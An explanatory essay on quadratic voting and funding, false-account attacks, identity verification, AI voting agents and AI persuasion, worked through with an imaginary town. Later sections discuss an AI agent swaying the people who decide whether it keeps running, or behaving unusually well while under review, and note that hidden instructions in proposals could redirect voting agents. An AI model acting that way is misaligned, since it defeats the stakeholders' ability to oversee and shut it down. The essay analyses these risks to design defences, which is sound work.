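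The reply is sound, but the line between the two kinds of decision is not fixed. Giving the buses ten units is an ordinary allocation unless it determines whether the last bus leaves before the hospital's night shift ends. The town could give every resident an equal vote on a minimum level for each service, and let people bid only for what is left. The insurer would then have good reason to argue for low minimums, so the vote that sets them would need more protection than the auction.

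## Quadratic rules: making each extra unit of influence cost more

Quadratic rules are a compromise between giving everyone one vote and open bidding, in which an insurance company could outbid 2,500 bus riders. People can buy more influence with money or credits, but each extra unit costs more than the one before.

Under quadratic voting, *n* votes on a question cost *n*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9 and ten cost 100. A resident of the imaginary town with 100 credits could put ten votes on one decision, or five votes on each of four.

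### Why the price is a square

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, give the reasoning behind the square:

1. An extra vote is worth the voter's stake in the outcome multiplied by the chance that one more vote will change the result.
2. Someone who already has *n* votes pays about 2*n* for the next one.
3. People buy votes until the next one costs more than it is worth. If everyone sees the same chance of changing the result, a person with three times the stake buys three times as many votes.
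4. Each side's votes are then proportional to its total stake, so the side with more at stake wins.

Suppose 51 residents mildly favour a change, and 49 oppose it and care three times as much. If each supporter buys one vote and each opponent buys three, the opponents win by 147 to 51. Other pricing rules would reflect how much people care less accurately. At a flat price per vote, the people who cared most would keep buying while everyone else bought nothing. If *n* votes cost *n*³, a person would have to care nine times as much to buy three times as many votes.

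In Lalley and Weyl's model, people choose between two options, pay for votes with money and act independently. Each person knows their own stake and how stakes vary across the population. Lalley and Weyl prove that, under these assumptions, the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows.

The proof is harder than the four steps suggest, because voters don't all see the same chance of changing the result. If most people favour one side, an opponent with an extreme stake may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to single-handedly overturn the decision. The chance that such a person exists is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, but the threat makes the leading side buy more votes than it otherwise would.

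*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version of quadratic voting in which voters get equal credits instead of using money. The paper shows that this version isn't strategyproof, because people can sometimes gain by giving more votes to another option than to their real favourite.

### Topping up many small gifts

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, extended the idea to projects that anyone can propose. In quadratic funding, people give what they like to a project, and a sponsor tops up the gifts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on until the project has

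*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

If Ida, Jon and Kay each gave £10 towards their £90 forecasting model, it would receive (3 × √10)², or £90. The sponsor would pay £60 of that. If Ida gave £30 alone, the sponsor would add nothing.

The case for this formula is that it counters free riding. Suppose every extra pound makes the forecasts slightly better. In an ordinary collection, Ida stops giving when another pound of spending is worth less than £1 to her, ignoring what it is worth to Jon and Kay. Under quadratic funding with three equal gifts, an extra pound from Ida raises spending by about £3, so she keeps giving until another pound of spending is worth a third of a pound to her. Jon and Kay do the same. The group therefore stops when another pound of spending is worth £1 to the three of them together, which is what it costs. With unequal gifts the fractions differ, but they still add up to one.

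Buterin and colleagues assume that the organisers can tell participants apart, that people care only about their own benefit, that the value of one project doesn't depend on another, and that wealth is fairly distributed. In their basic proof, they also assume that contributors ignore the cost of the subsidy. If contributors pay for it through taxes and take this into account, projects may get too little funding.

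The subsidy can far exceed the donations. A hundred people giving £1 each would bring a project £10,000, with £9,900 from the sponsor. Two hundred would bring it £40,000. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) explains that schemes in practice therefore use a variant with a limited pool. Buterin and colleagues propose one version that pays only a fraction of the full subsidy. If that fraction were a tenth, the project with a hundred donors would get £1,090. A limited pool also makes projects compete, because a larger subsidy for one leaves less for the others.

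### Letting stakeholders start and stop an AI agent

The fullest proposal for applying these ideas to AI comes from Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*. It is a mathematical model in which the people an AI agent affects decide, period by period, whether it may run and how much computing time it gets:

1. Outside evaluators certify the limits within which the agent is safe, including a ceiling on its computing time. The organisation running the agent puts up a bond.
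2. Verified people contribute credits to a market for running the agent or to a market against it. As with provision-point pledges, they get refunds if it doesn't run, with a bonus for having contributed early.
3. The quadratic funding formula turns each side's contributions into a score.
4. The agent runs only if it is within the certified limits, the score in favour reaches a quorum, and that score exceeds the score against by a set margin. The margin for starting is at least as large as the margin for continuing.
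5. A larger lead brings more computing time, up to the ceiling. No contribution can raise the ceiling.
6. The agent's hardware receives a signed licence with a computing budget and an expiry date, and stops the agent when either runs out.
7. If an inquiry finds that the agent did harm, the bond goes to the objectors it harmed.

In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters give 4 credits each and one objector gives 36. The square roots of the supporters' credits add up to 10, and squaring that sum gives them a combined weight of 100. The objector's weight is 36. The agent can run, even though the objector gave more credits than all the supporters together.

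Suppose the town adopts this design with a quorum of 80, a starting margin of 50 and a continuing margin of 20. Each point of the lead brings one unit of computing time, up to 60. A lead of 64 would start the agent with 60 units. If the score against it rose to 70 the next month, the lead would be 30, too small to start the agent but enough to keep it running with 30 units. At 85, the lead would be 15 and the agent would stop. The two margins keep the agent from switching on and off with every small change in opinion, but they also favour an agent that is already running.

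The design gives up part of the efficiency argument for quadratic voting. Chandra and colleagues' main theorem assumes that people are willing to stake roughly what the outcome is worth to them. On that assumption, the agent in the example brings its supporters total benefits of 20 and costs the objector 36. The objector's stake is nine times each supporter's, so under quadratic voting the objector would buy nine times as many votes as each of them and win by nine votes to five, whereas under *Resourced Authority* the supporters win.

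Chandra and colleagues want this result because it stops a rich objector from overruling a broad group. The result looks worse if the objector is the one resident whose house will flood. The bond might compensate that resident, but only after the damage and only if the inquiry confirmed it.

### Nine accounts instead of one

Now suppose that the objector opens some false accounts and divides the same 36 credits among them.

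| Contributors | Credits spent | Sum of square roots | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five supporters giving 4 each | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Objector with one account | 36 | 6 | 36 |
| Objector with three accounts of 12 | 36 | 10.4 | 108 |
| Objector with nine accounts of 4 | 36 | 18 | 324 |

Three accounts are enough to outweigh the supporters, and nine outweigh them by more than three to one. If somebody divides *C* credits equally among *k* accounts, they count as

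(*k* × √(*C*/*k*))² = *k* × *C*

So *k* equal accounts multiply a person's influence by *k*, and unequal accounts multiply it by less. Quadratic voting has no final squaring, so *k* equal accounts multiply the number of votes by √*k*. For example, nine accounts turn 6 votes into 18.

The gain is even larger if the provider gives every account its own credits. Nine accounts with 36 credits each would count as (9 × 6)², or 2,916, which is 81 times the influence of one account. In general, *k* accounts would have *k*² times the influence of one.

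The square root that protects small contributors from a rich one therefore also rewards people for creating false accounts. Chandra and colleagues assume a separate system has already verified that each participant is a different person, so their theorems don't cover this attack.

### Which agents fit the design

Chandra and colleagues don't offer their design for every AI system. They want an identifiable community with a legitimate claim to decide, supporters as well as opponents, and an agent that operates repeatedly. The agent's effects should be reversible and should depend on how much computing time it has, and somebody should be able to check the results. They judge the fit as follows:

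| Fit | Agents |
|---|---|
| Strong | City or power-grid resource allocation; DAO treasuries; shared scientific computing and automated laboratories; maintenance of community-owned software |
| Medium | Control of environmental or other infrastructure; community content moderation; delivery of public services; member-owned businesses |
| Poor | General consumer chatbots; personal assistants; weapons and other irreversible uses; adversarial trading agents |

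The town's system belongs in the first row. OpenAI's chatbot belongs in the last, because its users aren't a bounded community and the harm it might do doesn't depend mainly on computing time. Content moderation gets only a medium rating because people disagree about whether removing a post did harm.

Several parts of the design depend on trust. Hardware can record which model ran and how much computing it used, but a person or institution has to judge whether the model caused harm. Chandra and colleagues let people challenge that judgment and appeal to a slower, more trusted process. They also suggest dividing the key that signs the licences among stakeholders' representatives or giving it to a regulator, because whoever holds it has the final power to start the agent. They leave open how to prevent an agent from swaying the people who fund it.

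Companies also have little reason to adopt a system that lets outsiders halt their products. Chandra and colleagues suggest capping a company's liability at the bond while its agent stays within its authorised limits, but the cap attracts only companies that would otherwise face serious liability. Without laws that impose such liability, they expect only cooperatives and similar communities to use the design. A town council could choose it without being legally required to.

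### Fifty DAO votes replayed

Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, estimated what false accounts could do to organisations that control real money. For each of the ten most recent completed proposals, as of April 2026, in each of five DAOs, they calculated what an attacker would have had to spend to match all the votes cast, both under one vote per token and under a quadratic rule in which an account's votes are the square root of its tokens.

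| DAO | Average cost, one vote per token | Average cost, quadratic rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 times |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 times |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 times |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 times |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 times |

At Uniswap, an attacker who put $74,900 in a single account would have bought only 0.38 per cent of the votes needed. The attacker gets the rest by splitting the money across accounts.

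Bennett and colleagues show why transaction fees don't solve the problem of splitting tokens across accounts, although supporters of quadratic voting have argued that fees make splitting too expensive. Suppose the fees for each new account equal the price of one token. The attacker does best by putting one token in each account, so a budget of 200 tokens pays for 100 accounts and 100 votes. A single account with 200 tokens would have about 14 votes. Doubling the budget doubles the attacker's votes, while an honest holder who doubles their tokens gains only 41 per cent. Doubling the fees would cut the attacker's votes by about 29 per cent, but the votes would still grow in proportion to the budget. Bennett and colleagues prove that attackers can achieve this proportional growth under any rule that bases votes only on an account's balance.

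The dollar figures are less certain than the proof because the replay assumes that honest voters would behave as they did under the existing rules. A visible attack might bring out more of them, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge, and large holders could split their own tokens. One voting address may also hold votes delegated by many people. Taking a single square root of the combined total undercounts those people, who might vote for themselves if the rule changed. Correcting for these effects would raise the estimated cost of an attack. But the attacker could sell the tokens afterwards, and would rarely need to match every vote because some honest voters would usually be on the same side.

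For a DAO that can't verify identities, Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring each proposal to pass two votes, one under a quadratic rule and one that gives each token one vote. An attacker with many accounts would still need enough tokens to win the second vote. A DAO that can verify some members could instead require a minimum number of them to vote in favour.

### Deals between real people

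Verifying identities doesn't stop real people from trading votes. Suppose a parent cares only about tutoring, a bus rider cares only about buses, and each has 100 credits. Voting separately, each can cast ten votes. If both put 50 credits on each issue, tutoring and buses each get 2 × √50, or about 14.1, votes. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, prove that two such people can't increase their votes by more than this factor of √2, or 41 per cent. By the same arithmetic, 100 people with 100 different causes could multiply each cause's votes by ten.

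Georgescu and colleagues found that opponents can gain from a deal too. If one resident plans to cast seven votes for a proposal and another plans to cast nine against, they can agree that the first will cast none and the second only two. The result is the same, but the first resident's cost falls from 49 credits to 0 and the second's from 81 to 4. They can then spend the savings on other decisions, which gives them an advantage over residents who found no partner.

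Each partner has a reason to break these deals. The bus rider could promise 50 credits for tutoring and then spend all 100 on buses. Georgescu and colleagues therefore recommend a ballot so secret that people can't prove how they voted. Yu and colleagues suggest changing the voters often, so that nobody can count on a returned favour in the next round. The town couldn't do this if all its residents voted every month, but it could draw a new panel by lot each time.

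Georgescu and colleagues also cite Weyl's result that a coalition must be large to spoil the efficiency of quadratic voting. They give the example of a coalition of about 6,000 people, the square root of California's population, which would be hard to organise. The same calculation for the town gives 100, and a parents' association could easily have that many members.

Yu and colleagues also simulated 10,000 rounds of a scheme in which 133 chosen voters reward 374 blockchain projects for past work. When projects coordinated their supporters, the average distortion score was about 0.25 under a quadratic rule but more than 9,000 under a mean or median rule. The comparison seems unfair because the published formulas for these attacks keep other voters' honest ballots under the quadratic rule but replace them with tiny amounts under the other two.

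### Gitcoin's false donors

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, adopted quadratic funding soon after it was invented. Gitcoin's rounds usually divide a fixed pool of $50,000 to $200,000, so every dollar that a fake donor draws from the pool for one project leaves less for the others.

Gitcoin's *Defending Quadratic Funding in Grants Round 10 and Beyond* reports "a significant uptick" in false-identity attacks in the ninth round, which it says was to be expected as the matching fund grew. It also warns that project owners might split one grant into several to get a larger share of the fund. Under the formula alone, they gain nothing if the same donors divide the same gifts between the parts. But most rounds cap each project's share, so owners who split a project can receive up to the cap for each part.

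Transaction fees had given Gitcoin some protection, because an attack was worthwhile only if it brought in more matching money than it cost. From the seventh round, a cheaper payment network removed much of that cost, according to Gitcoin. A false donor who gives to only one project is easy to spot, so many attackers also gave to legitimate projects to avoid detection.

Gitcoin responded by counting a donor's gifts at up to 150 per cent of their normal weight if the donor verified their identity. This rewards honest donors for verifying, but the extra 50 per cent is less than the doubling a second account can bring. The bonus therefore has to be combined with other ways of finding false accounts.

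Projects can also attract real donors who don't care about them. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants*, a forum post from organisers of similar rounds, reports that projects, including at Gitcoin, do better when they promise donors free tokens. These donors would pass an identity check because they are real people giving their own money.

### Discounts for donors with something in common

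Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, interviewed eight volunteers who managed Gitcoin funding rounds. Six said that quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects too much, and some called it a "popularity contest". Donors had no time to assess every project, so they often chose ones they had heard of or had a connection to.

Miller and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that people care only about themselves. Suppose one project benefits two people and another benefits one person with hundreds of friends. If the friends donate out of loyalty, the second project can receive nearly all of the pool. Every donor is real and none has lied, but the formula counts each friend as someone who benefits.

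Their remedy is to discount donors who belong to the same groups. Ordinary quadratic funding in effect pays a subsidy for every pair of donors, based on √(*c*ᵢ × *c*ⱼ). The new rule pays for pairs of groups instead:

1. For two groups, add up the gifts from people who belong only to the first, and separately from people who belong only to the second. The rule divides the weight of anyone in several groups among them.
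2. Multiply the two totals and take the square root.
3. Do this for every pair of groups, counting each pair in both directions, and add the results.

Five donors who give 4 each normally attract a subsidy of 80 on top of their 20, and they still do if each belongs to a different group. If three belong to one group and two to another, the subsidy falls to 2 × √(12 × 8), or 19.6. If all five belong to the same group, it is zero. If the town used this rule and recognised the objector's nine accounts as one group, they would count as 36 again instead of 324.

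Recognising groups is the hard part. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated everyone who had given to the same project as a group. An attacker could avoid this by having their false accounts give to different projects from one another, and Gitcoin's attackers were already making extra donations to disguise themselves. Community Notes on X has the same weakness.

All eight managers thought the new rule distributed money better. Gitcoin's platform introduced the rule in late 2023 and then hosted 38 rounds, 32 of which used it or a blend with the old rule. Those 32 rounds gave away about $4 million. This is good evidence that organisers liked the rule, but weaker evidence that the money went to better projects, because Miller and colleagues designed the rule they were evaluating and nobody measured what the projects achieved.

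Half of the managers worried that fewer people would take part, because donors could no longer be sure that their gifts would attract a subsidy. One manager also complained that the rule penalised people who had independently decided that the same projects were good. This could happen to the town's bus riders if they lived in the same few streets and the council used neighbourhoods as groups. They would want the same service because they had the same need, but the rule would discount their support as if they were following one another, and whoever drew the neighbourhood boundaries would decide by how much.

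## False identities, personal AI agents and an AI that sways its own voters

Any channel that counts people needs a way to check that they are different people. *Identity Amortization* (2026) starts from the computer scientist John Douceur's result that, without a central authority, a system can't in general stop one participant from posing as many. In the imaginary town, the council is that authority because it keeps a list of residents. A chatbot company knows its users only as accounts, so it has to use someone else's identity check or create its own.

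### Five ways to count people

| Check | What it stops | Whom it excludes | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official identity | Several accounts per person, if the state is honest | People without papers | Full identity to the issuer, possibly nothing to the provider |
| Paid accounts | Free mass registration | People who can't spare the fee | Payment details |
| Iris scan | Registering the same eyes twice | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use one | Biometric data to the company that scans |
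| Vouching | Accounts that no member knows | Newcomers and isolated people | Who knows whom |
| Random sample | Little by itself, but it makes thorough checks affordable | People who turn down the invitation | Details of the few people drawn |

**Official identity** is the strongest of these where it exists. *Clear Human Web* (2026) repeats two old objections, that no single body has the trust of users worldwide and that requests for sensitive information scare people away. Its own design has the member states of the European Union check identities, since they already hold the information. Each person can then give a website a limited number of tokens per period, and the tokens carry no personal details. For a ballot, the limit would have to be one token per person. But a company with users in a hundred countries would need a hundred trustworthy issuers, and a dishonest government could issue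 credentials to citizens who don't exist.

**Paid accounts** often cost an attacker less than the entry requirement suggests. If a provider requires only a working phone, an attacker may be able to use one phone to register several accounts in turn, which lowers the cost of each. Requiring accounts to be a few months old doesn't help much. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes an online shop that advertises Gmail accounts from about $1.37 and offers some that are three months old.

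**Iris scans** are the best-known biometric check because of World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) explains that people can verify themselves with a selfie, an official document or an in-person scan by a device called the Orb. Each business that uses World chooses the level it requires, so a "verified human" may have sent only a selfie. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that by October 2026 World was offering its checks to banks and using them to verify AI agents.

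Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* lists nine places, including Brazil, Spain and Kenya, that have investigated or banned World or its scanner. World has also given people digital tokens for being scanned, and some of those people needed the money. "The money will help me," a bus terminal worker in Nairobi told a reporter in 2023, in an interview cited by the privacy group EPIC. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US military research centre, warns that anyone who compromised such identities could use them to exclude particular people or groups. Excluding real voters would be as useful to someone trying to sway a vote as adding false identities.

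**Vouching** relies on people who know the newcomer. In Duniter, a family of cryptocurrencies, members certify newcomers, and *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) examines how far rules about the network of certifications limit false accounts. Proof of Humanity requires a photo, a video and a member's vouch, and then lets people challenge the entry. *Proof-of-Social-Capital* (2025) predicts that undetected duplicates will become more likely as a registry grows, because catching them takes constant vigilance.

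Software can also search the network for groups of accounts with few links to other accounts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that these methods assume honest people are well connected, and that some of these methods fail against attacks at the edge of the network. A resident who moved to town last week would also be at the edge and could look much like a false account.

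**Random samples** contain about the same proportion of false accounts as the whole user base, but they are small enough to check. If a tenth of a company's million accounts are false, about 100 of a sample of 1,000 will be false too. The company could interview those 1,000 people by video, which it could never do with a million, and everyone outside the sample would keep their privacy. An attacker with 2,000 accounts would expect only two places in the sample and would need two convincing people to fill them.

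### Real people who rent out their accounts

In 2023 Gizmodo relayed a report that people in China were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. The company replied that the sellers were handing over verified World IDs, not the scans themselves. The difference affects the sellers' privacy, but a buyer who wants votes needs only the IDs. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* reports a later allegation that the price was as low as 50 cents, based on a screenshot that a blockchain investigator shared.

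At Aarau's turnout, 300 votes would control a quarter of the town's budget under Equal Shares. An insurance company could rent those votes for $9,000, at $30 each.

None of the five checks prevents this, because they can establish that an account belongs to a distinct person, and the seller is one. Asking for a new scan at every vote would make renting harder, but the seller could pass the scan and then vote as instructed. A secret ballot helps more, as it does against vote trading, but secrecy is hard to guarantee when people vote at home on their phones. Estonia lets online voters change their vote later, which protects them if somebody watched them vote the first time. It wouldn't help if the buyer had taken over the account.

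Sampling makes it harder to rent accounts, because the insurer would have to rent them from thousands of people before the draw to be sure of a few places in the sample. After the draw, it would need to pay only the people chosen, so the council should keep their names secret until they have decided.

### When an AI agent votes for its user

A resident could also let an AI agent vote on their behalf without being paid to do so. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) reports that agents on the UOMI Network, a blockchain project, already vote on behalf of token holders according to rules set in advance. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes agents that would do the same for shareholders in companies.

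The case for these agents is that few people have time to take part. Three to five voters can settle most votes at Compound and Uniswap, according to research cited in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes agents that would watch for important proposals and vote even on a Sunday night or during a summer holiday. Such agents might have helped Compound's members in 2024, when voting on the Golden Boys' successful proposal took place mostly over a weekend.

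Agents can also predict preferences that a party label misses. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazilian volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main presidential candidates' programmes in 2022. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than assuming that everyone preferred their own side's policies. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

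### How well agents represent people

An AI agent can predict most individuals' votes correctly and still be unfair to groups. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave two models short profiles of Americans who had reported how they voted in 2012, 2016 or 2020, and asked how each person had voted. For the 5,141 people in the 2020 data, both models were correct about 85 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the overall Democratic share by only 3.1 percentage points, but it put men's support for the Democrat 10.6 points too low. In all three elections, it made the gap between men and women about three times its real size.

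Asking Claude again didn't help, because it gave the same answer in all five attempts for more than 99 per cent of people. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community increased its errors. In the 2020 data, its error for Native Americans rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although there were only 89 of them. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut the largest gender error by 42 per cent, but leaving out race increased the average racial error by the same percentage. No simple rule therefore determines which personal details an agent should ignore.

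A personal agent would know far more about its user than a short profile contains, but that may not be enough to predict the user's answers accurately. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built AI copies of real people from their answers to over 500 questions, then compared the copies with the people on 164 new measures in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the copies scored 0.748. Copies that knew only basic facts such as age, income and politics scored 0.746, and a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734. The full copies were better at ranking people, but their correlation with the real answers was only about 0.20.

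The choice of model can also change the result. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026), which simulated South Korea's 2025 presidential election, one model overestimated support for Lee Jae-myung by 11.8 points and another underestimated it by 17.2. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model recommending parties to German voters agreed with a method based on experts' ratings in just under 70 per cent of cases and hardly ever recommended two parties, Die Linke and BSW.

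### Errors that don't cancel out

Random mistakes matter little in a large vote. Suppose the town's residents favour tutoring over forecasts by 52 to 48 per cent, and each agent has a 15 per cent chance of voting the wrong way. If the mistakes are independent, tutoring still wins by about 51.4 to 48.6. If the same number of mistakes all affect votes for tutoring, it loses by 37 to 63.

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of one model forecast together and measured how closely their errors matched. With *n* forecasters and an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

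*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The correlation was 0.68, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve this problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) objects that such figures depend on the baseline. Two models that both fail on hard questions will seem to share errors even if neither influenced the other. This is a good reason not to accuse the companies of copying each other, but a shared error distorts a vote whatever caused it.

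The voting rule also matters. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* describes tests of more than 50,000 AI stand-ins for people who abstained, in 363 budget votes and national elections. Majority voting could be much more sensitive to the stand-ins' mistakes than proportional methods such as Equal Shares.

Some errors come from agents answering when they should abstain. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models often act as if a person's stated preferences settled a question when they don't. For example, a resident who has told an agent only that they take the bus to work hasn't said anything about flood forecasts. If thousands of agents make the same guess, the council will see a consensus among residents who never gave an opinion.

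### Who controls the agents

As with bidding agents, the maker of a popular voting agent could shift many results through the agent's default instructions. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes agents that copy their users' views from agents that act in what they judge to be their users' interests. The second kind might vote more wisely, but it would give the maker more power, because the maker would have to decide what counts as a user's interest.

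Gamba and colleagues point out that every agent needs infrastructure, data and an objective, and that whoever controls any of these limits what all agents can do. A resident could choose among fifty agents that all depend on the same few companies.

Outsiders could influence the agents too. Gudiño-Rosero also studied hidden instructions in the text that AI systems read when they look for a consensus. A budget proposal containing such an instruction could redirect every agent with the same weakness, and the agents' users might never read the proposal.

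*Toward Web 4.0* describes a limit on the share of votes that AI agents may control, but found no DAO that enforces one. The town could apply such a limit to each underlying model, so that agents running on the same model would count together even if they were sold under different names. A simpler rule would let agents recommend a vote but require the resident to confirm it. Some residents would approve everything without looking, but others could catch mistakes. If a resident didn't respond, the ballot would stay blank.

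The conflict of interest is worst when residents' agents run on the same model as the system they are voting about, because the system would then, in effect, help decide its own budget.

### Counting minds that the system has changed

The system could also influence the vote by talking to the voters. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem for their design, in which residents pledge credits for or against running an AI agent. The agent has no credits to pledge, but it can persuade the people who do, or behave unusually well while they are deciding. The researchers see no parallel in older research on funding public goods, because a proposed project such as a bridge can't influence the people deciding whether to fund it.

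In the town's version of the design, the agent stopped when its score of 100 was only 15 ahead of the score against it. Each of its five supporters had given 4 credits. If the agent had persuaded one more resident to give 4 credits, its score would have risen to 144 and its lead to 59, and it would have kept running with 59 units of computing time. The formula would have counted everyone's credits correctly, and all six supporters would have passed an identity check because they were real people.

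Chandra and colleagues would call a mechanism robust if its decision stayed the same whenever the agent shifted people's valuations by no more than a set amount. They don't know how to build one. It's also hard to say which shifts should count. A parent who supports the tutor because their child's marks improved has learned something relevant, but the council couldn't distinguish their 4 credits from those of a parent whom the tutor had merely flattered.

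### How far AI can shift opinions

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had chatted about something neutral.

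| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

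When 2,782 people answered again five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. It also found that conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single written message from the same model.

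AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. The two studies had 14,779 participants in total. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

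The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. A shared AI system might therefore have the best chance of surviving a petition or a round of pledges if it left its critics alone and reminded satisfied users to take part.

These experiments paid people to hold long conversations with a stranger, whereas a town's residents might close the window after one message. None of the experiments had an AI argue about its own future. But a tutoring system talks to the same families every week, so they may already trust it, and it could renew an effect before it faded. Some of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o described a continuing relationship with it, which an experiment based on one conversation would not capture.

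### Remedies, and the gaps they leave

**Judging the system by audited results** would make it less useful for the system to charm people. Chandra and colleagues settle compensation and forecasts by audit findings, regardless of how people feel about the agent. But people's contributions still determine whether the agent runs, so an agent that won them over would keep running until an audit exposed its failures. The town could also stop the agent automatically if it missed more than a set share of floods. That works for harms an auditor can measure. If the tutor were making pupils worse at thinking for themselves, people might not find out for years. Chandra and colleagues say this kind of accountability doesn't apply where harm is diffuse, delayed or disputed. In those cases, the council would have to rely on opinion.

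**Separating the system from the vote** means it shouldn't run the ballot, summarise the arguments or contact residents to promote a particular result. The council could enforce this by using other software for the ballot and summaries, and by checking the system's messages. Residents would still form opinions while using the service, and a complete ban on discussing the budget would stop the system from answering fair questions about how ten fewer units would affect it. The company that built the system could also campaign openly or pay somebody else to.

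Chandra and colleagues also want a vote against the agent to lead to a pause and a review, with a chance to respond, instead of an immediate permanent shutdown. This protects a useful system from a sudden campaign based on false claims, but it also gives a persuasive system more time to sway voters unless it has no contact with residents during the review.

**Neutral information** could come from a panel that writes one short statement for each side. Equal length matters because much of AI's advantage came from the number of claims it made. A delay of a month or more between the campaign and the vote would let some of the effect of any single conversation wear off. But somebody has to choose what goes into the statements, and a second AI used to check them might share the first one's errors. Hackenburg and Wagner's team add that even when both sides have equally capable AI, the companies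 that supply it could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

The council could at least measure the system's influence by choosing 300 residents at random before a vote, having the system decline to discuss the budget with them, and comparing their anonymous votes with everyone else's. If all 300 voted, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more, so a smaller influence could still decide a close vote undetected. The comparison would also miss anything residents had come to believe about the system before the experiment began.
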